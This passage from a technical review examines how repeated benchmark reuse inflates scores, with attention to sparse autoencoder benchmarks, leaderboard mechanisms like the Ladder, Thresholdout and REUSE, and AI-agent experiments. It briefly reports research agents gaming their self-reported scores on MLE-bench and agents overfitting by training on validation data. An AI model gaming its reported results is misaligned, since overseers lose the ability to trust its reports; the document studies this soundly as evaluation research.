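Zrnic and Hardt also assume that analysts remember only to a limited precision. Once an old score's influence falls below that precision, it can't affect the next design, so only recent scores count in the tree of possible designs. If a score's influence halves each round, it falls below 1% after seven rounds. If it shrinks by 10% each round ($\lambda = 0.9$), this takes 44 rounds. If only the last seven scores matter, the bound on the gap for 100 rounds on 1,000 items falls from 59 points to about 17.

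They prove a similar result for analysts with an anchoring bias, who respond less and less to new scores, provided the benchmark adds noise to its answers. Some standard algorithms fit these descriptions. For example, gradient descent with shrinking steps behaves like an analyst with an anchoring bias.

Forgetting old results helps prevent overfitting only if those results stop influencing later choices. Zrnic and Hardt show that limiting an analyst's view to the last few questions and answers gives no protection in general, because the analyst can store older results in the wording of the next question. SAE development is somewhat similar. A researcher may forget which score led them to lower the learning rate, but the lower rate stays in the code, and the next design inherits it along with every other earlier choice.

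AI agents that can reread their own reports, as Claude could in Chanin's tuning experiment, may forget even less. Claude tended to build on its early successes, which resembles anchoring, but nobody has measured whether its response to new scores faded quickly enough for the theory to apply.

### Good methods have short descriptions

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) look at the final method instead of the search that led to it. At most about $2^b$ methods can be described in $b$ bits. For a method with a description of that length, the bound for a fixed list therefore limits the gap to order $\sqrt{b/n}$, however many scores the researchers saw.

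The length depends on who reads the description. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything the field knew when the test set was created, but nothing learned since. "Train with momentum 0.9" needs no explanation, because momentum is an older technique. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, is newer than the test set and may have become popular because it scored well there, so the description has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits. The referee trains the model from new random starting values, so the description doesn't need to include the network's millions of parameters.

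Describing ResNet-152 by this method takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how one encodes English and whether the referee already knows the training procedure of an earlier network, AlexNet. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the correct label was missing from ResNet-152's top five guesses 4.49% of the time. The bound puts its true error rate at no more than 7.4% to 9.5%. This rules out severe overfitting, but the bounds are too loose to confirm small differences between models, such as ResNet-152's lead over DenseNet-264, which had a measured error of 5.29%.

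Arora and Zhang also criticise the other explanations. They think the idea that researchers have short memories can't be tested. They object that the similarity calculation assumes unrelated errors on hard examples, which is difficult to verify. They also find it unclear what the result about many classes implies for real datasets such as ImageNet, since it relies on an unnatural distribution.

SAE designs can be described briefly, which helps limit overfitting. The main idea of a Matryoshka SAE with four levels fits in one line: "sum the loss over four nested parts of the dictionary, each twice the size of the last". At Arora and Zhang's rate of one bit per character, that is about 86 bits. A description of this length limits the gap to about 3 points if the sample is 35,000 independent texts, but to 53 points if the sample is 113 datasets, which is too loose to be useful. A short description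 is good protection against fitting particular texts, but this bound provides almost no assurance against fitting a few concepts.

### Passing on a strategy in 32 tokens

Researchers can test this explanation with AI agents, because a new agent has no information about an earlier agent's experiments except what its instructions contain. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used Claude Opus agents on eight machine learning tasks, including predicting income from census data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying images, and training a small language model.

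For up to several hundred rounds, an "explorer" agent changed the training code, trained a model and saw its score on validation data, but not the validation examples. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A "reproducer" agent had to implement the strategy using only that prompt, the training data and some starter code. The reproducer could not see any scores or tune its settings.

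Some of the prompts were extremely terse. One for a language model began "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn nobias", which specifies the number of layers, their width and several other design choices.

With 32-token prompts, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The prompts mattered, since reproducers with a blank prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. A language model strategy with about 30 non-default choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but did much worse at 8.

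The explorers' scores on separate holdout data also closely tracked their validation scores on all eight tasks. Two of the tasks, census income and film reviews, have only two classes, so having many classes can't explain the lack of overfitting there.

These results fit the description-length explanation, but the guarantee is weaker than the experiment suggests. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the formal bound for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 validation examples is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because agents use only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The bound also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. With a tolerance of 5%, a reproducer could score 4.7 points below an explorer's 94% and still pass, which is a large gap compared with the leads SAE researchers care about.

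The reproducers also had much more information than the sleeping referee. Claude's training covered many techniques that became popular after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appeared, so a few tokens can refer to ideas that researchers selected partly using those tests. Similarly, the word "Matryoshka" may be enough for a recent model to build that kind of SAE, but the design is well known partly because it did well on SAEBench. Bertran and colleagues discuss the related risk that the model memorised validation data during training. They consider this unlikely to explain their results but don't rule it out.

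Other work with research agents is less reassuring. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions for AI agents. It attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to using the same validation set to guide the search and choose the winner. It adds that bugs can inflate validation scores. The agents in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues may have done better because separate software calculated the scores and the validation sets were large.

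### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues also limited the explorer's feedback to a single bit after each attempt, showing whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This method is similar to Blum and Hardt's Ladder but stricter. Over three runs per task, the holdout performance of explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded that of explorers that saw full scores on all eight tasks.

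One-bit feedback allows a much tighter guarantee, because it leaves few possible histories. The experiment allowed 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 attempts, which gives about 14 million possible histories. Each history leads to one final model, so the bound for a fixed list of 14 million models applies. For the $j$th improvement in $T$ attempts, the gap is at most

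$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the accepted risk of error, here 5% divided by seven. With 5,000 validation examples, the limit rises from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper calculation for accuracies far from 50% roughly halves the limit for the final CIFAR-10 model. The actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

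The same formula gives very different results for the sample sizes in SAE benchmarks. Its limits are pessimistic because they allow any score from 0 to 100%. The last column below instead assumes that a design's gain over an older one is normally distributed across datasets or tasks, with a standard deviation of 3 points. It also ignores noise from individual texts.

| Independent sample | First improvement | Seventh improvement | Seventh, if gains vary by 3 points |
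|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples | 2.4 | 4.7 | not applicable |
| 113 datasets | 16 | 31 | 1.9 |
| 35 tasks | 28 | 56 | 3.4 |
| 5 datasets | 75 | no limit | 8.9 |

Under the more realistic assumption, a search like this is unlikely to account for all of a three-point lead on 113 unrelated datasets, but it easily could on five. The 3-point spread is a guess, and the calculation applies only if the team sees nothing except the one bit.

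SAEBench reveals far more than a single-score leaderboard, because it reports many separate metrics. In the attacks by Allouah and Duchi on language model benchmarks, the gap between reused and held-out scores averaged 8.4 points when attackers could see some separate task scores, and 4.1 when they saw only new records in the overall average. Both figures are the 90th-percentile gap on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi conclude that good experiences with single-score leaderboards may not carry over to benchmarks with several metrics.

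One-bit feedback might also be less useful for tuning dictionaries. Bertran and colleagues suggest that it worked because their agents were often choosing between very different strategies with large effects. SAE variants usually differ much less, so noise would often determine whether a new variant counted as an improvement.

### Agents that could see the test data

Bertran and colleagues deliberately caused overfitting to check that their method could detect it. They gave explorers the validation examples and labels and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On some tasks they also added incorrect labels or shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200.

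The explorers often overfitted. For 38 of the 102 records they set, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers, now with 128-token prompts, could not match the explorer's validation score on any of these 38. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so the method flagged every record with the large gap and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest.

These agents overfitted mostly by training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned their models on it, and others mixed it into the training set. That is a different problem from adaptive reuse. Bertran and colleagues say they didn't try to model every subtle form of benchmark overuse. They also changed several conditions at once on some tasks, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

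The experiment is still a warning for SAE research, because SAEBench's test material is public. An agent that tunes dictionaries on its own server could read the test texts unless someone blocks access. Human researchers are unlikely to train on the test texts, but they can see which concepts their design handles badly and adjust the design for those concepts.

A reproducer might not detect this subtler kind of overfitting. For example, Claude chose a correction size of 0.3 for its LISTA encoder. Choosing one of eight possible values takes only three bits, so the number would easily fit in a short prompt. A new agent that received it could build the same encoder and get the same high score on SynthSAEBench's standard model, even if 0.3 suited no other model. A three-bit choice can't inflate the score by much on a test with thousands of independent items, but here the sample is a single artificial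 model, and three bits may be enough to fit it.

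## Does it help if the benchmark reveals less?

Test items can influence a later design only through what people learn from the scores, so revealing less about the scores is one way to limit overfitting. The one-bit experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest that a search can still make progress with very little feedback. But many of the gains of one sparse autoencoder over another are only a point or two, and a rule that hides chance differences of that size would also hide real improvements.

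### Submission limits and rounding

Kaggle mainly limits how often a team can submit, and it also rounds scores a little. Neither measure protects much unless it is severe. To hold the boosting attack to a one-point gap, a host would have to limit each contestant to about 35 submissions on a test of 35,000 independent items, or about five on a test of 5,000. Rounding would have to be coarser than about 1.4 points for 5,000 items, or 3.2 points for 1,000.

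Such strict limits on submissions also hinder honest work. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, object that the limits keep contestants from refining their models, which is the purpose of the public scores. Other mechanisms therefore allow many submissions but restrict how much the benchmark reveals after each one.

### Thresholdout

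Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets an analyst work freely with a training set but keeps the holdout set behind an algorithm. The analyst can ask for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy. The algorithm starts with a threshold, for example 4 points, and a budget of corrections. For each question it does the following:

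1. If no budget remains, stop answering.
2. Compute the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
3. Add random noise to the threshold.
4. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the training average.
5. Otherwise, return the holdout average with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.

Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of the training set and 68% of the holdout set. Thresholdout will usually return 70%, and the analyst learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If the holdout figure is 60%, Thresholdout will return a figure close to 60%, and the analyst will have used up one correction.

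Without noise, an analyst could adjust a function until Thresholdout's answer switched between the training average and the holdout average, and learn about individual holdout items. Thresholdout therefore adds noise to both the switching point and the corrected answers. This is the differential privacy method from the 2014 theory, but only questions on which the analyst has overfitted the training set count toward Thresholdout's limit. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number of corrections grows no faster than the square of that size.

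Dwork and colleagues tested it on data in which the measurements had no relationship to the label. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the measurements whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. From these, it took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and used a vote among them to predict the label.

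The true accuracy of any such vote is 50%. With an ordinary holdout set, the vote scored over 63% on both sets, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the overfitting. When the analyst had to check correlations through Thresholdout, the vote no longer overfitted the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold. In a second version, 20 of the measurements carried a weak signal, and using exactly those 20 would have given about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

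The experiment used smaller settings than the proof requires. The proof's settings are far from practical, and Dwork and colleagues didn't intend them for direct use. The theorem requires about 55 million holdout items for a benchmark to give 100 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten corrections. Splitting the data into 100 slices and using a new one for each question would require only about 166,000 items in total.

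Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found the same problem with noisy answers generally. Even their improved guarantees beat simple splitting only when both the dataset and the number of questions are large, which they call a major obstacle to adoption. Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets any method propose an answer with a margin of error, then checks it on held-out data. A failed check makes later margins wider. In their simulations, this beat splitting from about 2,000 items upwards. However, most simulated questions did not depend on earlier answers, and the margins they report were between 5 and 17 points, much wider than the gaps between SAE designs.

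The threshold is a problem for dictionaries too. If a team tunes its design until the score on the public set is 3 points too high, a threshold of 4 points will usually let the inflated score through. A lower threshold would catch it but use up the budget faster, especially if the public and private sets contain different concepts, because their scores would then differ even without overfitting.

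### The Ladder

The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt, gives up on scoring every submission accurately. It keeps track only of the best score so far. If $\hat S(f_t)$ is the measured score of submission $t$ and $R_{t-1}$ is the score now on display, the new display is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \hat S(f_t)\ \text{rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } \hat S(f_t) > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

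With a step $\eta$ of 1 point and a displayed score of 72, a submission that scores 72.6 leaves the display at 72, while one that scores 73.4 changes it to 73. The contestant who scored 72.6 can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

The display can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times, because each rise is at least one step and scores stop at 100%. The whole history therefore has a short description, a list of which submissions raised the display and to what value. This leaves far fewer branches in the tree of possible designs. With the best choice of step, the error in the displayed best score after $k$ submissions is at most of order

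$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for plain scores under attack. The number of submissions now hardly matters, but the cube root makes precision expensive. By the rule of thumb that Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, derives from a slightly improved bound, a precision of 10 points takes about a thousand test items and a precision of 1 point takes about a million. This leaves out constants and logarithms. For 100 submissions and a 5% risk, the full bound calls for more than ten times as many.

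A good step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version without one. This version accepts a new score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In their simulated competition with 4,000 public labels, an attack adapted to this version gained no more than the luckiest of the random submissions would have.

They also tested the Ladder on a real Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs, with 200 teams, 1,785 usable submissions and 3,600 public test examples. They recomputed the rankings as if the competition had used it. Among the top ten, two teams swapped places on the private ranking and three changed places on the public one, but most of the top ten were too close to separate statistically. Contestants had barely overfitted, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking.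 It can't show how contestants would have managed with less feedback, because they saw full scores throughout.

### Ways around the Ladder

In 2016, Chaibub Neto and colleagues, who work on biomedical competitions where data can be scarce, found a serious weakness. An attacker first submits a separate model for each measurement, using only that measurement. The last submission that raised the displayed score must suit the public test set, so the attacker keeps its measurement and tries adding each of the others in turn. Each round adds one measurement that fits the public answers by chance.

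One simulation had 120 samples, about 40 of them public, and 1,000 measurements unrelated to the answers. After ten rounds, the model's squared error was about 0.4 on the public set, but its true error was about 1, the same as always guessing the average. Ten rounds take nearly 10,000 submissions, far more than an honest team would make, but an automated search could make that many. The attack also worked on brain scans from 628 people after the experimenters shuffled the answers.

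Chaibub Neto and colleagues' fix, LadderBoot, replaces each score with an average over a few random resamples of the test set. With ten resamples, the attacker struggled to see which submission had raised the displayed score, but 100 or more left too little noise to hide it. An attacker can still submit the same model many times and average the answers, so they recommend rejecting duplicates or keeping a limit on submissions. They suggest that a host who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 or 300, but they have no theorem for any particular number.

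Zheng describes other ways around the Ladder. It restricts each account separately, so a contestant who uses a new account for every submission faces no restriction. Exact rankings also reveal information, even without scores. A contestant with two accounts can submit a list of answers from one and the same list with one answer changed from the other, see which ranks higher, and repeat this with the better list until every answer is right.

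The version without a fixed step is vulnerable to small changes, because its margin depends on how much two submissions differ and almost vanishes when they are nearly identical. Correcting one answer out of $n$ raises the score by $1/n$, which equals the margin and so doesn't count as an improvement. Correcting two raises it by $2/n$, which exceeds the margin of about $1.4/n$, so Zheng's attacker changes two answers at a time. Variants of one SAE design are also likely to agree on nearly every item, so this version could accept very small chance gains between them.

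### REUSE

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) go further and withhold scores altogether. Their method, REUSE, is for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that test well. In each round, a proposer suggests up to $K$ candidates, which are modified versions of the current system. An evaluator compares each candidate with the current system on the same hidden test items and ignores items on which both succeed or both fail. On the remaining items, a candidate that is no better than the current system wins at most half the time on average. The evaluator therefore calculates the probability that a fair coin, flipped once for each of these items, would land heads at least as many times as the candidate won.

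If that probability is low enough, the evaluator promotes the candidate, which becomes the current system. The proposer learns only which candidate won promotion, if any. In round $t$, after $p$ earlier promotions, each comparison gets an error allowance of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\;(p+1)(p+2)\;\binom{t-1}{p}\;K^{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk for the whole run, such as 5%. Half of the allowance goes to the coin test and half to an estimate of how large the improvement is.

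The binomial coefficient counts the possible sets of rounds in which the $p$ earlier promotions happened. The powers of $K$ count the possible winners of those rounds and the possible candidates being tested now. Together they count every history that could have led to this comparison. The other factors keep the total risk below $\alpha$ however long the search runs. For any one history, the candidates don't depend on the test items, so the bound for a fixed list applies. With 95% probability, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on new items of the same kind.

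The allowance has to shrink because promotions leak information too. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that attaches a useless random feature to each small real improvement. Each promotion reveals that the test items happen to favour that feature. After enough promotions, the proposer combines these features into one candidate that is no better than the current system. This candidate still passes the test unless the threshold for promotion has risen fast enough.

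### The 200-round experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on recognising a type of forest from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a machine learning pipeline. The hidden test had 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Another 50,000 examples, which no method could use, showed whether each promotion was a real improvement. They ran each method 30 times with each test size. The gains in the table are the final system's true improvement in percentage points.

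| Rule for promotion | False promotions, 2,000 items | Gain, 2,000 items | Gain, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite: any gain on the test, edits one of the four best so far | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Best of K: any gain on the test, edits the current system | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Ordinary significance test at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 possible comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
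| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

Elite made 89 false promotions, 20.7% of its total and the highest share of any method, while REUSE made none. However, hiding the scores may not explain much of this difference. With the ordinary significance test, the proposer saw full scores, yet only 2% of promotions were false. Dividing the 5% significance level among all comparisons eliminated false promotions, also with full scores, but blocked many real improvements on the smaller test. In this experiment, requiring statistical evidence before accepting a change removed most of the errors.

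False promotions also did little harm. Best of K finished level with REUSE at both sizes. With 2,000 items, after 200 rounds of choosing by raw score, its seven-point gain looked 0.43 points larger on the reused test than it really was, compared with 0.05 for REUSE.

REUSE also used other data. Its proposer received detailed scores on 20,000 development examples, and a candidate reached the hidden test only after a clear gain on those examples. In a follow-up with 2,000 hidden items, candidates reached the hidden test about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues ran a version that used the hidden test in every round, it again made no false promotions but averaged only one promotion per run with 2,000 hidden items and 3.3 with 10,000.

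The hidden test did matter when the development data was poor. With only 500 development examples and a looser screen, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the current system. A version that skipped the hidden test promoted six such candidates in ten runs.

### The smallest gain worth submitting

REUSE can promote only gains large enough to stand out from chance at its strict error allowance. Sun and colleagues give the approximate limit as

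$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which the two systems get different results. Suppose an SAE team tests one design per round, is in round 10 with two earlier promotions, and accepts a 5% risk for the whole run. The allowance is then $0.05/(110 \times 12 \times 36)$, or about one in a million, and the logarithm is 14.5. If the two designs differ on 10% of items, the limit is 2.4 points with 5,000 independent items and 5.4 points with 1,000. In the second case they differ on about 100 items, and the new design has to win roughly three-quarters of them.

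The next table shows how the limit changes, still with 10% disagreement:

| Situation | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 35,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison planned in advance, 5% risk | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| REUSE, round 10, two promotions, one candidate per round | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| REUSE, round 10, two promotions, eight candidates per round | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| REUSE, round 100, five promotions, one candidate per round | 8.3 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

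By round 10, the guarantee makes the smallest detectable gain about three times as large as it would be for a single planned comparison. A three-point lead over Matryoshka could pass with 5,000 items but probably not with 1,000. The least noisy metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* can distinguish scores about one point apart, but REUSE would need about 29,000 independent items to detect a one-point gain in round 10.

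Close variants of one design differ on fewer items, which lowers the limit but also lowers the largest possible gain. If two variants differ on 25 of 1,000 items, the new one would have to do better on all 25 to pass.

All of this assumes that texts are the right sample. A team that wants its result to hold for new concepts could instead count each dataset as a win or a loss. In the same round-10 situation, a design would have to win about 83 of 113 unrelated datasets. If its gain varied between datasets by 3 points, as in the earlier examples, that would take an average gain of about 2 points. With 35 unrelated tasks, it would have to win 32, which would take an average gain of about 4 points. With five datasets, even winning all five would not be enough, because a useless design does that about 3% of the time.

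### Running a private test for dictionaries

None of these mechanisms works on SAEBench as it stands, because anyone can download the test material and see every score. A team could follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily and ignore small improvements, but readers of its paper couldn't check that it had. A guarantee requires someone outside the team to hold the data, run the evaluations and control what the team learns about the results.

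Evaluating forty variants would take about three days on one gaming graphics card, which is manageable. The host would also have to decide whether to test trained dictionaries or designs. A REUSE result could be correct that one dictionary beats another even if the difference comes from a lucky training run, which is a real danger on sparse probing with one latent. To test designs, the host would have to train each one several times, which can take far longer than the evaluations.

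Separate limits for each team wouldn't be enough, because teams build on each other's published designs. The host would need to keep one submission history for the whole field, so the bar would rise with every team's submissions. Zheng's warning about contestants with many accounts applies even if everyone is honest.

Multiple metrics raise a similar problem, because researchers learn much more from eight yes-or-no answers per round than from one. Dividing the 5% risk equally among eight metrics raises the round-10 limit with 5,000 items only from 2.4 points to 2.6. But if all eight metrics used the same test items and any combination of answers were possible, the limit would be about 4.9 points. Using separate private items for each metric would avoid most of that increase, because researchers would learn nothing about one metric's items from another's answers. SAEBench doesn't have that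 separation, since three of its metrics share datasets.

The host would also need a rule for designs that improve one metric and worsen another, which is common for SAEs. Sun and colleagues leave secondary metrics to future work. Some scores, such as F1 and SCR, are not simple averages over items, so the standard tests don't apply to them directly. Chaibub Neto and colleagues extended the Ladder to such scores by repeatedly reweighting the test items at random and checking how often the new submission still scores better.

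The biggest drawback for researchers may be the loss of detail. Someone who sees that a "mammal" latent doesn't activate on pigs learns something about how dictionaries fail and may think of a remedy. A result of "not promoted" gives no such clue, and researchers can't tell from it whether the idea was bad or there was a bug. A mistake like the one that misled Claude in Chanin's tuning experiment would be harder to notice from a single bit.

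The REUSE experiment showed its proposer error rates for 14 different parts of the development data and used the hidden test only to decide promotions. As a similar compromise, SAEBench could serve as the development data, with its texts and scores open to everyone, alongside a private test that researchers rarely use. Designs might still overfit SAEBench, but a gain that existed only there would seldom pass the private test.

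Noise and secrecy don't fix an invalid metric. For example, SCR at 500 latents tended to favour worse dictionaries on Chanin's artificial data. If a host ran REUSE with SCR at that setting, researchers could move steadily towards worse dictionaries even if every promotion was correct by that metric.

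## What can fresh test material show?

To find out whether existing designs have overfitted a public benchmark, someone has to score them on new material. Hiding scores can slow overfitting, but it can't show whether overfitting has already happened. Replacing test material before designs have come to suit it can also prevent overfitting. Detecting overfitting is easier than preventing it, because detection needs only one new test set.

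### A replication for dictionaries

Recht and colleagues checked ImageNet models by collecting new photographs in the old way. A similar replication for sparse autoencoders could work like this:

1. Freeze the code and settings of two groups of designs. The control group dates from around SAEBench's release, like the 252 SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues published. The other group consists of later designs whose makers watched their SAEBench scores as they worked.
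2. Write down which comparisons will count, before anyone sees new data.
3. Collect new concept datasets by the procedure that produced the old ones.
4. Train every design from several random seeds, and score the results on both suites with the same code.
5. Compare each later design's gain over the control designs on the old suite with its gain on the new one.

In a made-up example, an early design scores 72% on the old datasets and 69% on the new ones, while a later design scores 76% and 71.5%. Both designs score lower on the new datasets, perhaps only because those datasets are harder. But the later design's lead over the early one also shrinks from 4 points to 2.5, so the estimated inflation in its gain on the old datasets is 1.5 points.

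Harder datasets can also shrink gains, so the control group needs several designs of different quality. If the gap between a good and a bad control design shrinks in the same proportion as the gains, the new datasets probably just make differences between designs smaller.

The third step is the hardest. Recht and colleagues could follow written labelling instructions, but the contents of a suite of concept datasets depend largely on which labelled collections its builders happened to find. The first team probably took the cleanest ones, leaving stranger material for the replication.

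### How many new datasets?

Suppose again that one design's gain over another varies across datasets with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 points. If neither design has adapted to the old suite, the average gains on $m_{\text{old}}$ old and $m_{\text{new}}$ new datasets differ only by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an inflation of $\delta$ points at the 5% significance level, $\delta$ must be 2.8 standard errors of that difference (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power):

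$$\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_{\text{old}}}+\frac{1}{m_{\text{new}}}} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad m_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\delta^2}{7.85\,\sigma^2}-\dfrac{1}{m_{\text{old}}}}$$

For 1 point of inflation and an old suite of 113 datasets, the denominator is $1/70.6 - 1/113$, or 0.0053, so the replication needs about 188 new datasets. With an old suite of five, the denominator is negative, so no number of new datasets would be enough. The gain on those five datasets has a standard error of 1.3 points, which new data can't reduce.

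| Old suite | Smallest detectable inflation, unlimited new datasets | New datasets to detect 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets | 3.8 points | impossible | impossible | 38 |
| 35 unrelated tasks | 1.4 points | impossible | 36 | 5 |
| 113 datasets | 0.8 points | 188 | 21 | 5 |

The figure of 188 is very sensitive to how much gains vary between datasets, because 1 point is close to the smallest inflation that can be detected with an old suite of 113. If gains varied by 2 points instead of 3, about 43 new datasets would be enough, but if they varied by 4, no number would be. Noise from individual texts also raises the requirement, from 188 to about 366 if each dataset has 1,000 test texts and exactly one of the two designs is right on 20% of them. A team should therefore measure the spread of gains on the old suite before collecting new datasets.

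Even an ideal replication would often miss overfitting in a single design. Suppose a team picks the best of forty equally good variants whose gains vary independently. A test with unlimited new datasets would flag the winner as overfitted only about 64% of the time, however large the old suite was.

Testing several later designs together reduces the number of new datasets needed. If four otherwise unrelated designs are each compared with the same early one, their gains have a correlation of about 0.5 because they share that reference. Detecting an average inflation of 1 point across the four then takes about 72 new datasets instead of 188. Detecting it would show that the field as a whole had overfitted the suite, but not which design was responsible for the inflation.

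A rough version of this test needs no new data. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, SAEBench's maintainers added sae-probes, a suite of 113 datasets, after the benchmark's publication. A team that tuned a design on the original sparse probing tasks before then could not have fitted it to the added datasets through SAEBench. Someone could now remove any overlap between the two suites and compare the gains on each. The test could detect an inflation of 1.6 points if the original 35 tasks are unrelated, or 3.8 points if they are so closely related that they count as only five unrelated tasks. However, different people assembled the two suites, so a difference in gains could also come from the kinds of concepts they chose.

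Rankings are easier to interpret than inflation but less sensitive. With 113 old and 188 new datasets, the difference between the gains measured on the old and new sets has a standard error of 0.36 points. Two designs less than about 0.7 points apart could therefore swap ranks by chance.

### Texts written for each latent

Finding 188 labelled datasets would be slow, so researchers have begun to use language models to write test material. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses generated texts to test how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. This reliability matters because a latent for harmful requests is of limited use if it fires on only half of them.

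For each latent, the evaluation collects 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini reads these passages and writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The prompt does not describe the latent, since in early trials descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because they were too general.

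A low score could reflect bad writing by the generator rather than a bad latent. To check this, human judges compared new passages with a latent's real examples, without knowing where the new passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The check covered only 62 generated passages, all for latents with high interpretability scores, but it suggests that most of the failures were due to the latents and not the generator.

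Tian and colleagues tested latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million. Of the 1,347 that had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of their new passages. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, for all seven kinds of SAE they tried.

Every dictionary gets its own passages, so a team can't tune a design to a fixed list of texts or concepts, but it can still tune to the scoring rule. A latent that fires on every text would have perfect sensitivity, so readers also need a score that penalises latents without a clear meaning.

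The method also skips latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stop firing when the evaluation shortens their examples. These filters removed 35% of latents on average from SAEBench's dictionaries and 79% from the million-latent ones. A design could raise its average score by making its difficult latents too rare to qualify.

### Pairs that differ in a chosen way

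Other researchers generate material in pairs, so that they know in advance how the two inputs differ. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of contrasting stories about each of 1,000 subjects. To choose the subjects, they filtered 117 million Wikidata entries down to about 16,000 familiar things, drew 1,000 at random and reviewed them by hand.

CE-Bench averages each latent's activation over each story, giving vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$ for a pair. A contrastive score $C$ takes the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$, after rescaling to make latents comparable. An independence score $I$ does the same for the difference between $V_1 + V_2$ and its average over all pairs. The final score is

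$$C + I - 0.25\,S$$

where $S$ measures how many latents fire. On 48 ready-made SAEs, the final score put 77.3% of pairs in the same order as SAEBench's interpretability scores, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on those same 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. Since they tuned only one number, the bias from this choice is probably small, but the correlation of 0.71 isn't an independent test of the formula. They had another 45 SAEs, but these had no SAEBench scores to compare with.

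CE-Bench is a fixed, public dataset, so designs can overfit to it. For replication, the method used to build it is more valuable than its stories because it can produce new test sets. Few other interpretability benchmarks could be redrawn so easily. The pool of 16,000 subjects could supply up to fifteen more sets of 1,000, minus any subjects that fail the review, and each set would contain new concepts as well as new texts.

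Images allow a stricter version of the same idea. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built two sets of synthetic image pairs, synCUB and synCOCO, in which exactly one attribute or object changes, such as a bird's belly going from plain to striped. The paper's dictionaries come from image models, not language models.

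They first use human annotations to find the latents that best match each attribute, allowing a small group of latents to represent one attribute. They then feed both images of a pair to the SAE. Latents matched to "striped" should switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. A latent that only tracked a background common in photographs of striped birds would pass the matching step but fail on the pair.

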